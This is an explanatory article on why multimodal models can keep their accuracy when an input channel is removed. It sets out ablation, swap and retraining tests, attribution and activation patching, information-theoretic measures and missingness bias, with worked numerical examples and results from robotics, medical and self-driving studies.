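# Why a model stays accurate when an input is missing: telling adaptation, ignoring and uninformative inputs apart

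## What can explain a model that keeps its accuracy without an input?

Many machine-learning models are multimodal, meaning they take in more than one kind of data. A speech recogniser may combine the sound of a voice with video of the speaker's lips. A self-driving car combines cameras with radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by laser. A model that forecasts dementia may use brain scans, spinal-fluid tests, genes and memory scores. An input channel, or modality, is any separable source of input, such as an image, a sound track, a depth map or a written instruction.

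In everyday use, a multimodal model can lose an input because a camera fails or a network drops video frames. In dementia care, Kamalov (2026) notes in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, PET scans are expensive and patients frequently decline lumbar punctures. Developers therefore test these models by removing an input and measuring accuracy again, and sometimes the accuracy hardly changes.

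A model may keep its accuracy without an input because training has prepared it for the loss, or because it got little out of that input in the first place, whatever its training. *Breaking the Modality Barrier* (2026) favours the first explanation for a model that predicts cybersickness, the nausea some people feel in virtual reality, from sensor data such as eye tracking. The researchers trained the model with modality dropout, which hides whole channels at random during training. On one data set, the error stayed within a narrow range whichever channel they removed, and they count such results as confirmation that modality dropout prepares a model for the loss of a sensor. But the correlation between predicted and actual sickness on that data set was only 0.14 with every channel present, and it rose to 0.21 without eye tracking. The researchers attribute the rise to gaps in the recordings,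 since 14 of the 38 participants had no eye-tracking data. The error may have stayed steady simply because the model got little out of any one channel.

A steady score has several possible explanations. The channel may be uninformative, meaning that it adds nothing to what the other channels already supply. This is a property of the data and is true or false before anyone trains a model. The model may instead have ignored the channel all along, which is a property of one trained model while the channel is present. Or the model may adapt by using the remaining inputs differently once the channel is absent, which can only be established by comparing the model with and without the channel. Because these explanations describe different things, more than one can be true. A model may ignore a channel because the channel is uninformative, and a model may adapt to the loss of a channel that it never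 needed.

Two measurements help to distinguish the effects of the data from those of the model. Benefit is how much better a model trained with the channel performs than a comparable model trained from the start without it (the retrained reference). Reliance is how much a trained model's performance falls when a tester destroys the channel's content. A blank test replaces the channel with an empty, constant or average value. A swap test replaces it with the same channel from another example, so the values look normal but belong to the wrong case. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) formally defines reliance as the model's loss after a swap divided by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the swap doubles the loss.

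A model can rely on an input without benefiting from it. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured both reliance and benefit for simulated robot arms that pick up cubes using colour cameras and a depth sensor. When they raised the sensor's noise to a hundred times its real level, depth no longer gave a significant benefit, but blanking the depth map still cut the success rate by at least 29 percentage points. Some of that fall probably occurred because the network was never trained on blank maps, but the arms were clearly still using depth.

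### A two-input example

Suppose a model predicts y from two inputs, x1 and x2. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target is y = x1 + x2 + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both inputs. The model's score is its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its prediction and y. The inputs can't predict the noise, so the lowest possible score is 1, which a model achieves by computing x1 + x2.

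When x1 is missing, its average value of 0 takes its place and a missing-input flag marks it as absent. Because x1 and x2 are correlated, x1 can still be estimated from x2. The best estimate is 0.9 × x2, so the best prediction of y becomes 1.9 × x2. The part of x1 that x2 can't predict has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which brings the error to 1.19. A model that responds to the flag by raising its weight on x2 from 1 to 1.9 has this error, as does the retrained reference, which learns the weight of 1.9 from the start. A model that doesn't respond to the flag still adds 0 and x2, so it misses all of x1 and has an error of 2.

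The swap test replaces x1 with the value from another example, and no flag marks the change. A model that uses x1 then has an error of 3, because the wrong value, the lost true value and the noise each contribute a variance of 1. A model that ignores x1 and always predicts 1.9 × x2 has an error of 1.19 whatever is done to x1.

Two more cases use different data. In the first, y = x2 + noise, the correlation is still 0.9, and the model puts no weight on x1. In the second, x1 and x2 are identical and y is again their sum plus noise. The model adds the two inputs, but when the flag is set it doubles x2 instead.

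| Data | Model | Complete input | x1 removed and flagged | x1 swapped | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x1 + x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | Uses x1 and adapts | 1 | 1.19 | 3 | 1.19 |
| y = x1 + x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | Uses x1, does not adapt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.19 |
| y = x1 + x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | Ignores x1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| y = x2 + noise, correlation 0.9 | No weight on x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
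| y = x1 + x2 + noise, x1 = x2 | Weights both and adapts | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The removal column alone does not identify the cause. It shows 1.19 both for a model that adapts and for one that ignores x1, and 1 both for a model that never uses x1 and for one that relies on it heavily. Comparing removal with complete input helps, but it does not separate the model that ignores x1, the model for y = x2 + noise and the model with duplicate inputs. All three lose no accuracy when x1 is removed, for different reasons. The swap test distinguishes the model with duplicate inputs from the other two, because its error triples when x1 is swapped.

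The two remaining rows are flat, at 1.19 and 1, so the measured benefit of the channel is zero in both. In the first row the model fails to use a useful channel, while in the second the channel has nothing useful to add. We can tell these cases apart here because we know the variance of the noise. With real data, nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so the two cases look the same. The only way to show that the channel is useful is to find a model that does better with it.

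The last two rows also show how the explanations overlap. Where y = x2 + noise, x1 adds nothing and the model ignores it, so both descriptions are correct. Where the inputs are identical, x1 is redundant, meaning that it bears on the answer but adds nothing the other inputs do not supply, yet the model uses it and adapts when it is missing. An input can also be uninformative only when another input is present. For y = x2 + noise, x1 on its own would predict y fairly well, with an error of 1.19 against 2 for a model with no inputs, but it adds nothing once x2 is available. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an input is associated with the target at all from whether it is still associated given the other inputs, and warns that no single importance score answers both questions.

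Real models will often fall between the rows of the table, because a model can partly ignore an input. For example, a model might give x1 half its proper weight and compensate with a weight of 1.45 on x2. With complete input it scores 1.05, hardly worse than the best possible. Without x1, it scores 1.39 if it doesn't adapt, and after a swap it scores 1.64. A model can therefore ignore much of an input before its ordinary accuracy noticeably drops.

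The figures of 3 and 1.19 follow from general results. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that swapping an input in a linear model fitted by least squares adds, on average, twice the input's squared weight times its variance to the error. Here that adds 2 to the noise. Dropping the input and refitting adds only the squared weight times the variance of whatever the other inputs cannot predict, which here is 0.19. As the correlation between the inputs approaches 1, the increase from refitting approaches zero, while the increase from swapping stays the same. Swapping therefore measures how much the model uses the input, while refitting measures how much information the data lose without it. In neural networks, the swap error is a less clean measure because swapping produces combinations that never occur in training. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a pregnant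 man.

Results close to the second row are common in practice. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text with images and tested them on text alone, across 27 combinations of architecture and data set. They also trained text-only classifiers as references. In 26 of the 27 combinations, complete input gave the best F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, on a scale to 100), the text-only reference came next, and the model tested without its images came last. A model that adapted fully would have matched the reference. Removing the images lowered the score by 4.74 points on average, but the loss ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 and was larger in designs that mix text and image more closely. At the low end of that range, a removal test alone would have shown that the score barely fell, but not why.

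### Attribution and activation patching

Blank and swap tests are forms of ablation, which means removing or overwriting an input, or a component inside the model, to see what changes. Attribution divides a prediction into shares, each credited to one input, and doesn't measure accuracy.

The best-known shares are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. If inputs are added one at a time, starting from none, an input's share is the average change in the prediction when it is added, taken over every possible order. The shares add up to the total change in the prediction, identical inputs get equal shares, and an input that never changes the prediction gets zero. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the method to audio-visual speech recognition, points out that the shares measure contribution to the model's prediction, not to its correctness.

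An input's share depends on which values stand in for the inputs that have not yet been added. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of choosing those values. The first draws the missing inputs independently of the known ones, and it credits only inputs the model uses. The second draws them according to their correlations with the known ones, so it can also credit an input the model doesn't use. For the model in the table that always predicts 1.9 × x2, x1 gets a share of zero under the first method but 0.855 × x1 under the second, because knowing x1 narrows down x2. Chen and colleagues also show that the second method assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it. Such a share reflects correlations in the data and is not evidence that the model uses the input.

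Attribution can even credit an input that the model never received. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid various combinations of four costly tests, and computed Shapley shares for a model that predicts the onset of Alzheimer's disease. Depending on how the model filled the gaps, between 12% and 23% of the total credit went to missing tests, rising to between 28% and 45% when all four were missing. Telling the model which tests were missing gave the lowest share, but no method brought it to zero. The filled-in value still enters the calculation, so the attribution method can assign it credit.

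Activation patching applies the idea of ablation to a model's internal values, or activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The experimenter runs the model on one input, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations, then runs it on a similar input, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten part has a causal role in handling the landmark. Overwriting with zeros would disturb everything that part does, whereas patching disturbs only what differs between the two inputs. For a missing channel, the obvious pair is a run with the channel and a run without it.

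The ambiguity in the removal column also applies to components inside the model. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, damaging one changes little, so an important component looks unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate and report that language models contain backup components, which compensate when another component fails, though usually only in part.

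Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time also generally cannot reveal whether a component's effect on the score would stay the same after an earlier component changed. Testing this requires changing both together. Adaptation is a dependence of this kind. In the table, the adapting and non-adapting models respond identically to a change in x2 while x1 is present, and differ only when x1 is missing. The dependence can be small, but measuring it still takes the joint test. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early language model, Kadu and colleagues found that changing an upstream component altered a downstream component's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

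### Why the cause matters

A model that ignores a channel wastes the sensor that supplies it. In the table, it scores 1.19 when 1 was achievable, and its failures never make the waste obvious. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Mandarin speech recognisers on sound and lip video while hiding more and more of the video frames. The more they hid, the better the recogniser coped with severe loss of video, but the worse it did when the video was complete. Its transcripts also became more like those of a recogniser trained only on sound. It became more robust to missing video by losing some of the help that video provides in noisy rooms.

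An adapting model has a different weakness, since it depends on detecting that an input is missing. If the flag is left out of the example, so that x1 reads 0, the adapting model scores 2, no better than the one that cannot adapt. If the sensor keeps delivering values, but from the wrong moment, the adapting model scores 3, much worse than the 1.19 it would score with the sensor unplugged.

Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, found this pattern at the self-driving company Zoox. They trained a detector on camera, radar and LiDAR and, in a fifth of cases, blanked the features from one of the three. Its F1 scores for cars and pedestrians were 52.8 and 28.2 with everything working, 52.9 and 30.1 with the camera's features blanked, and 36.6 and 6.3 with a camera image only 100 milliseconds out of date. The detector wasn't ignoring its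 camera, since an outdated image lowered its scores. It is harder to tell how much of the steadiness without the camera is adaptation, because there was no detector trained on radar and LiDAR alone for comparison. The steadiness is also partly due to F1 combining the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. Without the camera, the detector found fewer of the cars (69.6% against 74.5%), but slightly more of its detections were correct.

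The detector could have picked up the delay from its inputs, which included the time difference between each radar or LiDAR point and the camera image. But the sensors had always been in step during training, so that information had never been useful. When Fan and colleagues added a small proportion of out-of-step examples to the training data, the scores with a late camera recovered to 52.1 for cars and 26.8 for pedestrians.

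## Did the removed input carry anything the others lacked?

In the two-input example, the value of x1 followed from known variances. Information theory gives a definition that also works for images, sound and text. It starts from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(Y | X2) is the average uncertainty about the answer Y that remains for someone who has X2, and H(Y | X1, X2) is what remains for someone who has both inputs. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

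I(Y; X1 | X2) = H(Y | X2) − H(Y | X1, X2)

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the channel is uninformative.

Ordinary mutual information, I(Y; X1), measures the information X1 provides about Y on its own, which can differ greatly from what X1 adds to the other input. If the variables in the first row of the two-input table are Gaussian, x1 alone provides roughly 1 bit about y but adds only 0.13 bits to what x2 provides.

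### Irrelevant, redundant, unique and synergistic inputs

The next table shows four extreme cases in which X1, X2 and Y are each 0 or 1. In the redundant case, the two inputs are always equal, so two of their four combinations never occur. In the other cases, the inputs are independent coin tosses.

| X1 is | Rule | Y when X1, X2 = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Bits from X1 alone | Bits X1 adds to X2 |
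|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Y copies X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | Y copies X1, and X1 = X2 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unique | Y copies X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergistic | Y = X1 XOR X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Y is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits, it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either bit alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two together determine it. NLVR2, a benchmark that pairs two photographs with a sentence that is either true or false of them, comes close to this case. Models given only the photographs or only the sentence stay at about 50% accuracy.

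Only the last column bears on whether anything is lost when X1 goes. A channel that looks useless by itself can be indispensable.

Real inputs mix these cases. Partial information decomposition splits everything the two inputs jointly reveal about Y into a redundant part R, a unique part for each input (U1 and U2) and a synergistic part S. X1 supplies R + U1 on its own and adds U1 + S when X2 is already available (*How Vision Becomes Language*, 2026). Ordinary information theory gives only three independent equations for the four parts, so computing them separately requires a further definition of one of them (*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, 2014). The sum U1 + S, which is what X1 adds for a model that already has X2, doesn't depend on that definition.

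### Estimating the value of a channel by retraining

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The lowest achievable cross-entropy is H(Y | X2) with X2 as the only input and H(Y | X1, X2) with both inputs. The conditional mutual information is the difference between these two values, so it measures how much X1 can lower the best achievable loss. Researchers estimate it in bits by subtracting the full model's loss on held-out examples from that of the retrained reference.

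Accuracy is a coarser measure than cross-entropy. Suppose a model using X2 alone is right 70% of the time. Adding X1 splits the cases into two equal groups, one where the model is right 90% of the time and one where it can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy is still 70%, but the model can now match its confidence to each group, which lowers its cross-entropy by 0.15 bits.

The comparison is fair only if the full model and the reference model trained without the channel match in everything else, including training examples, number of steps and tuning effort. Removing a channel usually also removes the part of the network that processes it, which makes the reference model smaller. A useful control keeps that part but feeds it a constant during both training and testing. The constant carries no information, so any advantage of the full model over this control comes from the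 channel's content, not the extra parameters.

Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than the benefit being measured. The losses have to come from held-out data, because a low training loss can reflect memorised examples or accidental correlations as well as real signal, as *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) points out.

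### Why zero benefit does not prove that a channel is uninformative

Neither trained model will be the best possible one. If the full model ends up e_full bits above its lowest achievable loss, and the reference ends up e_ref bits above its own, the measured benefit is

I(Y; X1 | X2) + e_ref − e_full

The full model has more to learn, so it will often fall further short of its best possible accuracy than the reference does. The measured benefit is then a lower bound on what the channel adds. The model that ignored x1 in the two-input example is an extreme case, because its shortfall was as large as the channel's whole value and the measured benefit was zero. The bound can fail if the reference is badly tuned, because a worthless channel then looks useful.

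In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) produced a false zero under controlled conditions. They trained networks on images and recordings of digits to output four numbers. The first number appeared only in the image, the second only in the sound, and the third in both. The fourth was synergistic, as it was the last digit of the sum of one digit from each channel. Each number carried about 2.5 bits, after allowing for some deliberate errors in the labels. The networks learned the first three quickly, but the fourth stayed at chance until the training data included roughly 2,900 distinct examples with both channels present, shown about 40,000 times in total. Below that threshold, comparing models trained with and without sound would put the sound's benefit for the fourth number at zero, when its true value is 2.5 bits.

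On NLVR2, Ma and Narayanan found that the number of paired examples needed to get above chance varied from run to run. Their fitted estimate of the median was about 2,550, and some runs never got above chance. An average over seeds can hide this, so it's better to look at each run. If one seed in five shows a benefit on held-out data and the rest stay at chance, the input is probably informative but hard to learn from.

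An input can also carry information that no model anyone is likely to train could use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a chosen family of models, as how much better the family's best predictor with the input does than its best predictor without it. Processing the input, for instance by decrypting it, can increase usable information but not Shannon information. The retrained comparison estimates usable information conditional on the other inputs, so a result of zero applies only to the input, model family and amount of training data tested.

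### Positive controls

A positive control checks that the training procedure would have found a benefit if there had been one. The simplest is to train a model on the channel alone. If this model beats one with no inputs, the channel carries information about the answer and the network can learn from it, so redundancy with the other inputs becomes a more likely reason that adding the channel gave no benefit. If the model stays at chance, the channel may be irrelevant, or it may be informative only in combination with other inputs, as in the XOR row.

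Changing the training schedule can also reveal a benefit. Ma and Narayanan gave networks the same mixture of complete and single-channel examples in different orders. When they interleaved them, the loss on the synergistic number fell by 0.87 bits. When the complete examples came last, it fell by only 0.22 bits, and when they came first, the networks learned the number and then forgot it. Since only the order changed, these differences are entirely due to the training schedule.

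Another option is to use a different class of model or a better encoder for the neglected channel. This follows from Xu and colleagues' argument that a small classifier can use much more of the information in a pretrained image network's features than in the raw pixels, even though the features may hold no more information.

The most direct control is to plant information of known value in the channel and see whether the measured benefit rises accordingly. *DeepSuM* (2025) reports a simulation where an added channel improved predictions when it held information that the original lacked, but not when it repeated the original or held only noise. The planted signal must therefore carry information that the other inputs lack. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave a robot policy a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame. The policy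 never learned to use the tag, because the written instructions already let it fit the data. The tag would have failed as a positive control even with nothing wrong in the visual pathway.

No set of controls can prove that the benefit is exactly zero. They can only make a failure of training a less likely explanation.

### Do robots need their instructions?

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the retrained comparison to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Robot training data often show one task per scene, so a scene with a cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction to open it. Once the scene is known, the instruction can add no more information about the correct action than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If the scene always determines the instruction, the instruction adds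 no information.

Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and another with the instructions masked, then tested both on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. The model with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the vision-only model in 44.6%. With 50 trials per task, or 1,200 per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so chance alone could plausibly produce the 3.2-point gap.

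The two models also differed much more on some tasks than they did on average. The vision-only model did better on 10 of the 24 tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on one. It put a bottle in a cabinet in 70% of trials, compared with 46% for the model with instructions, but moved an object from a plate to a bowl in only 26%, compared with 60%. Some of these gaps are too large to be chance variation between trials. The instruction may matter more on some tasks, or the gaps may come from differences between the two training runs. Only repeated training runs could distinguish these explanations.

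A companion experiment used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. In three of them, each scene corresponds to a single task. In the fourth, LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer can correspond to several tasks.

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained on vision only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
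| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is a positive control for the other three. The same model, in the same training run, gained almost 88 points from instructions on LIBERO Goal, where the scene doesn't show which task to do. The small gaps elsewhere are therefore unlikely to mean that the model couldn't learn from language, and are better explained by instructions that repeated what the scene already showed.

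Lian and colleagues also trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator with scenes that look different from the training data. The vision-only model fitted the training data fairly well, with a loss of 0.13 compared with 0.08 for the standard model, which also received instructions. In the simulator, however, its success rate was close to zero, while the standard model reached 55.2%. Instructions that add little in familiar scenes can evidently add much more in unfamiliar ones, so an estimate of an input's value applies only to the conditions tested.

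Lian and colleagues conclude that standard models often ignore their instructions. The vision-only model can't establish this, because it never received any. Comparing it with a standard model measures how much training with instructions improves performance. Checking whether a trained model relies on its instructions calls for testing that model with blank ones, as in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). The 55-point gap in SimplerEnv even suggests that the model trained with instructions benefited considerably from them.

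The measured benefit of the instructions is a lower bound, because a different training method can increase it. LangForce, the same paper's remedy, changes the training objective to reward actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it would be from the scene alone. With the same instructions, the RoboCasa score rose to 52.6%, which widened the gap over the vision-only model from 3 points to 8. Part of that gain may come from the trainable tokens that LangForce also adds to summarise the inputs for the part of the network that controls movement. In SimplerEnv, those tokens alone raised success from 55.2% to 57.5%, and the complete method reached 66.5%. A stricter estimate would give the vision-only model the same tokens.

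### How many benchmarks need both the image and the question?

Retraining a large vision-language model for every benchmark takes a lot of compute, so Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, ran swap tests on existing models. They used 23 benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about images and scored the majority vote of three models of different sizes under four conditions: the correct image and question, a random image with the correct question, a random question with the correct image, and both at random. The last condition gives the chance level.

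Only four of the benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) required both inputs, meaning that accuracy fell to about chance when either one was wrong. POPE and MME include yes-or-no questions with opposite answers about the same images, so a model that ignores either input gets half of them wrong. On the other benchmarks, one correct input was often enough to keep accuracy well above chance. With the right question and a random image, accuracy was 35 points above chance on AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, and 26 points above on GQA, which tests visual reasoning. With the right image and a random question, it was 41 points above chance on MMBench. Madaan and colleagues argue that designers who tried to stop models from answering from the text alone often made it possible to answer from the image alone.

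Benchmark averages can also hide such shortcuts. On COCO, the question alone was of little use overall but gave substantial accuracy on questions about objects' relative positions. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) used a different method and found similar variation. Across 20 vision-language models and six benchmarks, synergy dominated on some benchmarks and information unique to the text dominated on others.

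A high text-only score means the question carries information about the answer. It doesn't show whether the image adds anything, which depends on how much better a model can do with both. A text-only score near chance doesn't prove that the text is uninformative either. Madaan and colleagues recommend testing models that have not trained on the benchmark, which avoids leaked answers but gives the models no chance to learn its regularities. A random image can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly from the text alone, as the swapped value did in the two-input example. The single-input scores are therefore best read as lower bounds on what each input supplies. In line with this, larger models scored higher from the text alone on AI2D and from the image alone on MMBench.

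### When the data are missing selectively

All these comparisons need examples in which every channel is present, and such examples may be unrepresentative. For instance, doctors order a biopsy after an abnormal mammogram, so patients with both results differ from other patients. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) shows how this selection distorts a channel's apparent value and how to correct for it.

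Choi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the XOR rule, where neither input alone predicts Y. Suppose that X2 and Y are missing in 20% of cases when X1 is 0 and in 80% of cases when X1 is 1. X1 is then 0 in 80% of the complete records. Y equals X2 whenever X1 is 0, so X2 alone predicts Y correctly in 80% of the complete records. A model with only X2 had an AUROC of 0.80 on these records, against 0.49 on the full data. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The missing data also distort the conditional information: X1 adds a full bit to X2 in the whole population but only 0.72 bits among the complete records, because X2 already seems informative about Y on its own there.

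The correction weights each complete record by one over its probability of being complete. Here a record with X1 = 0 has an 80% chance of being complete and gets a weight of 1.25, while a record with X1 = 1 has a 20% chance and gets a weight of 5. The two groups then count equally, as they do in the population. With real data, a separate model must estimate these probabilities from recorded variables. Choi and colleagues apply the weights both when training the models and when scoring them, because an unweighted test set would bring the distortion back. In the XOR example, the corrected score for X2 alone was 0.49, the same as on the full data. In simulations, weighting both stages gave estimates closer to the truth than weighting only one.

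They also applied the method to detecting structural heart disease in 98,397 patients with electrocardiograms, only 12,587 of whom had a chest X-ray. After correction, the share of the two tests' combined information that was unique to the X-ray fell from about 5% to 1.8%. It fell because the estimate of the information common to both tests rose from 0.10 to 0.48, while the amount unique to the X-ray was 0.01 both times, to two decimal places. With or without the correction, the X-ray seems to add little to the electrocardiogram. The corrected AUROC was 0.83 with both tests and 0.82 with the electrocardiogram alone.

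The weighting correction assumes that the recorded variables fully explain which data are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of being complete. Weighting can compensate if a LiDAR sensor fails in bad weather that the camera records, but not if it fails because of heat that no instrument records. It is impossible to tell from the data alone which of the two is happening.

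## How should an input be removed for a test?

Most models need a number in every input position, so a tester has to replace a removed input with something, and the measured loss depends on the replacement. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs, with replacements ranging from zeros to the output of image generators. Under their definition of removal, the prediction must no longer depend on the removed values. Blurring an image doesn't meet this definition, because large objects such as mountains remain visible. Replacing values with zeros or averages does, but can still disturb the model.

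The next table compares the main options. The errors come from the two-input example, where y = x1 + x2 + noise, the correlation is 0.9 and the model adds x1 and x2. For the placeholder and the flag, the error depends on whether the model learned in training to put more weight on x2 when x1 is absent.

| Removal of x1 | Error | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | What can the model do with the other inputs alone? | A model that never met a gap in training may handle it badly |
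| Zero | 2 | What does the model do if the channel reads zero? | Zero may be an extreme or meaningful reading |
| Mean | 2 | What does the model do if the channel is typical? | A typical reading is still a reading |
| Learned placeholder | 1.19 to 2 | How well does a model trained for the gap cope with it? | The result does not carry over to a model trained only on complete input |
| Swap | 3 | How much does accuracy depend on the correct value? | It creates impossible combinations |
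| Conditional draw | 1.38 | How much does accuracy depend on what the other inputs cannot predict? | A redundant input looks unused, even if the model relies on it |
| Removal with a flag | 1.19 to 2 | How does the model respond to a known absence? | The flag may help to predict the answer |
| Retraining without x1 | 1.19 | How much information do the data lose? | The score belongs to a different model |

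Setting x1 to zero and setting it to its mean give the same error here only because x1 averages 0. If x1 averaged 5, setting it to 0 would raise the error to 27, while setting it to 5 would keep the error at 2. Using the mean causes a different problem when very low and very high values are both dangerous, as with blood sugar. An average reading then indicates the least risk, so a model that receives it will treat an untested patient as healthy.

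### Blanks that damage the model

Blanking out part of an input can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't need that part. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues hid square patches of photographs from two image classifiers. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete grid of pixels. They could delete the patches for ViT-S, a vision transformer, because it handles an image as a set of separate patches.

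As the black patches spread, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the photograph. ViT-S kept its original answer for much longer and, when its answer changed, it usually changed to a related one. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

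The bias also makes attribution unreliable. LIME, a widely used attribution method, blanks out different regions of an image and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight blank colours, and the regions it ranked highest for ResNet-50 agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Hiding those regions changed ResNet-50's answers no faster than hiding random ones, because the damage from the blanks obscured any difference in importance.

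*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant regions were blacked out and the tumour was left visible. This classifier was also a vision transformer, so the architecture does not prevent such errors if the tester blacks out patches instead of deleting them. Built-in support for missing values can also make the bias worse, as it did for XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts empty entries directly, on two of the three medical tables that Sridhar and colleagues tested.

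They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without blanks:

bias = Σ q(c) × log(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for blanked inputs. The bias is zero when the shares match, but a shift in the shares isn't always a fault. If 60% of patients are healthy and the blank covers everything useful, the most accurate response is to answer "healthy" every time. A model that does this has a bias of 0.51, using natural logarithms.

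Sridhar and colleagues' remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores, multiplying them by a fitted matrix and adding fitted constants. This often reduced the bias as much as retraining did, and it raised accuracy on blanked inputs. The adjustment doesn't use the hidden content, so it can help separate the model's poor handling of a blank from the loss of information. In the two-input example, the model that does not adapt outputs x2 when x1 is blank. Multiplying that output by 1.9 cuts the error from 2 to 1.19. Blanking x1 had raised the error by 1, so 0.81 of that increase came from the model's handling of the blank and 0.19 from missing information. The improved score is the result of the model and the adjustment together, so it isn't evidence that the model adapts by itself.

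These experiments hid parts of an image, but a blank that fills a whole channel can be just as unfamiliar to a model. For example, a robot policy can behave differently when its depth map is blanked than when it is swapped for another. Researchers face the same choice of replacement when they ablate components inside a model.

### Swaps that create impossible combinations

Hooker and Mentch show how impossible combinations of inputs affect a flexible model. Their target depends only on x1, but x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 examples. Swapping x2 values between examples often pairs a high value of one input with a low value of the other, where the forest has no training data. Each tree then relies on distant examples, and x2 can affect which ones it uses. The prediction therefore changes with x2,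 which makes an irrelevant input look important. Separately trained neural networks gave widely varying predictions in these regions.

In a second simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first five had equal weights, but only the first two were correlated. When their correlation was 0.9, swapping ranked those two above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above an input with a weight 20% larger. The ranking was correct for linear models. The error came from combining correlated inputs with a flexible model, as most multimodal systems do.

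The swap correctly shows that the forest responds to x2 in those regions, but it is misleading evidence about ordinary operation, where such pairs never arise. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call unrestricted swapping flawed for this reason and propose conditional replacements. Their co-author Cynthia Rudin also co-wrote the 2018 paper that defined reliance by swapping. For images and questions, a simpler precaution is to swap photographs only between questions of the same kind, so that a question about a bus still comes with a street scene.

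### Draws that depend on the other inputs

A conditional draw replaces x1 with a value that plausibly occurs with the observed x2. In the two-input example, the inserted value and the true one each have a variance of 0.19 around what x2 predicts, so the error rises by 0.38, to 1.38. This method avoids impossible pairs, but the tester has to know how the inputs depend on each other. For images and sound, that means training a generative model, which introduces its own errors.

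Even a perfect conditional draw can hide a model's reliance on an input. When x1 and x2 are identical, drawing x1 given x2 restores the original value, so the error stays at 1 even if the model puts half its weight on x1. An unchanged score under this test therefore means that the model ignored the input or that the input was redundant.

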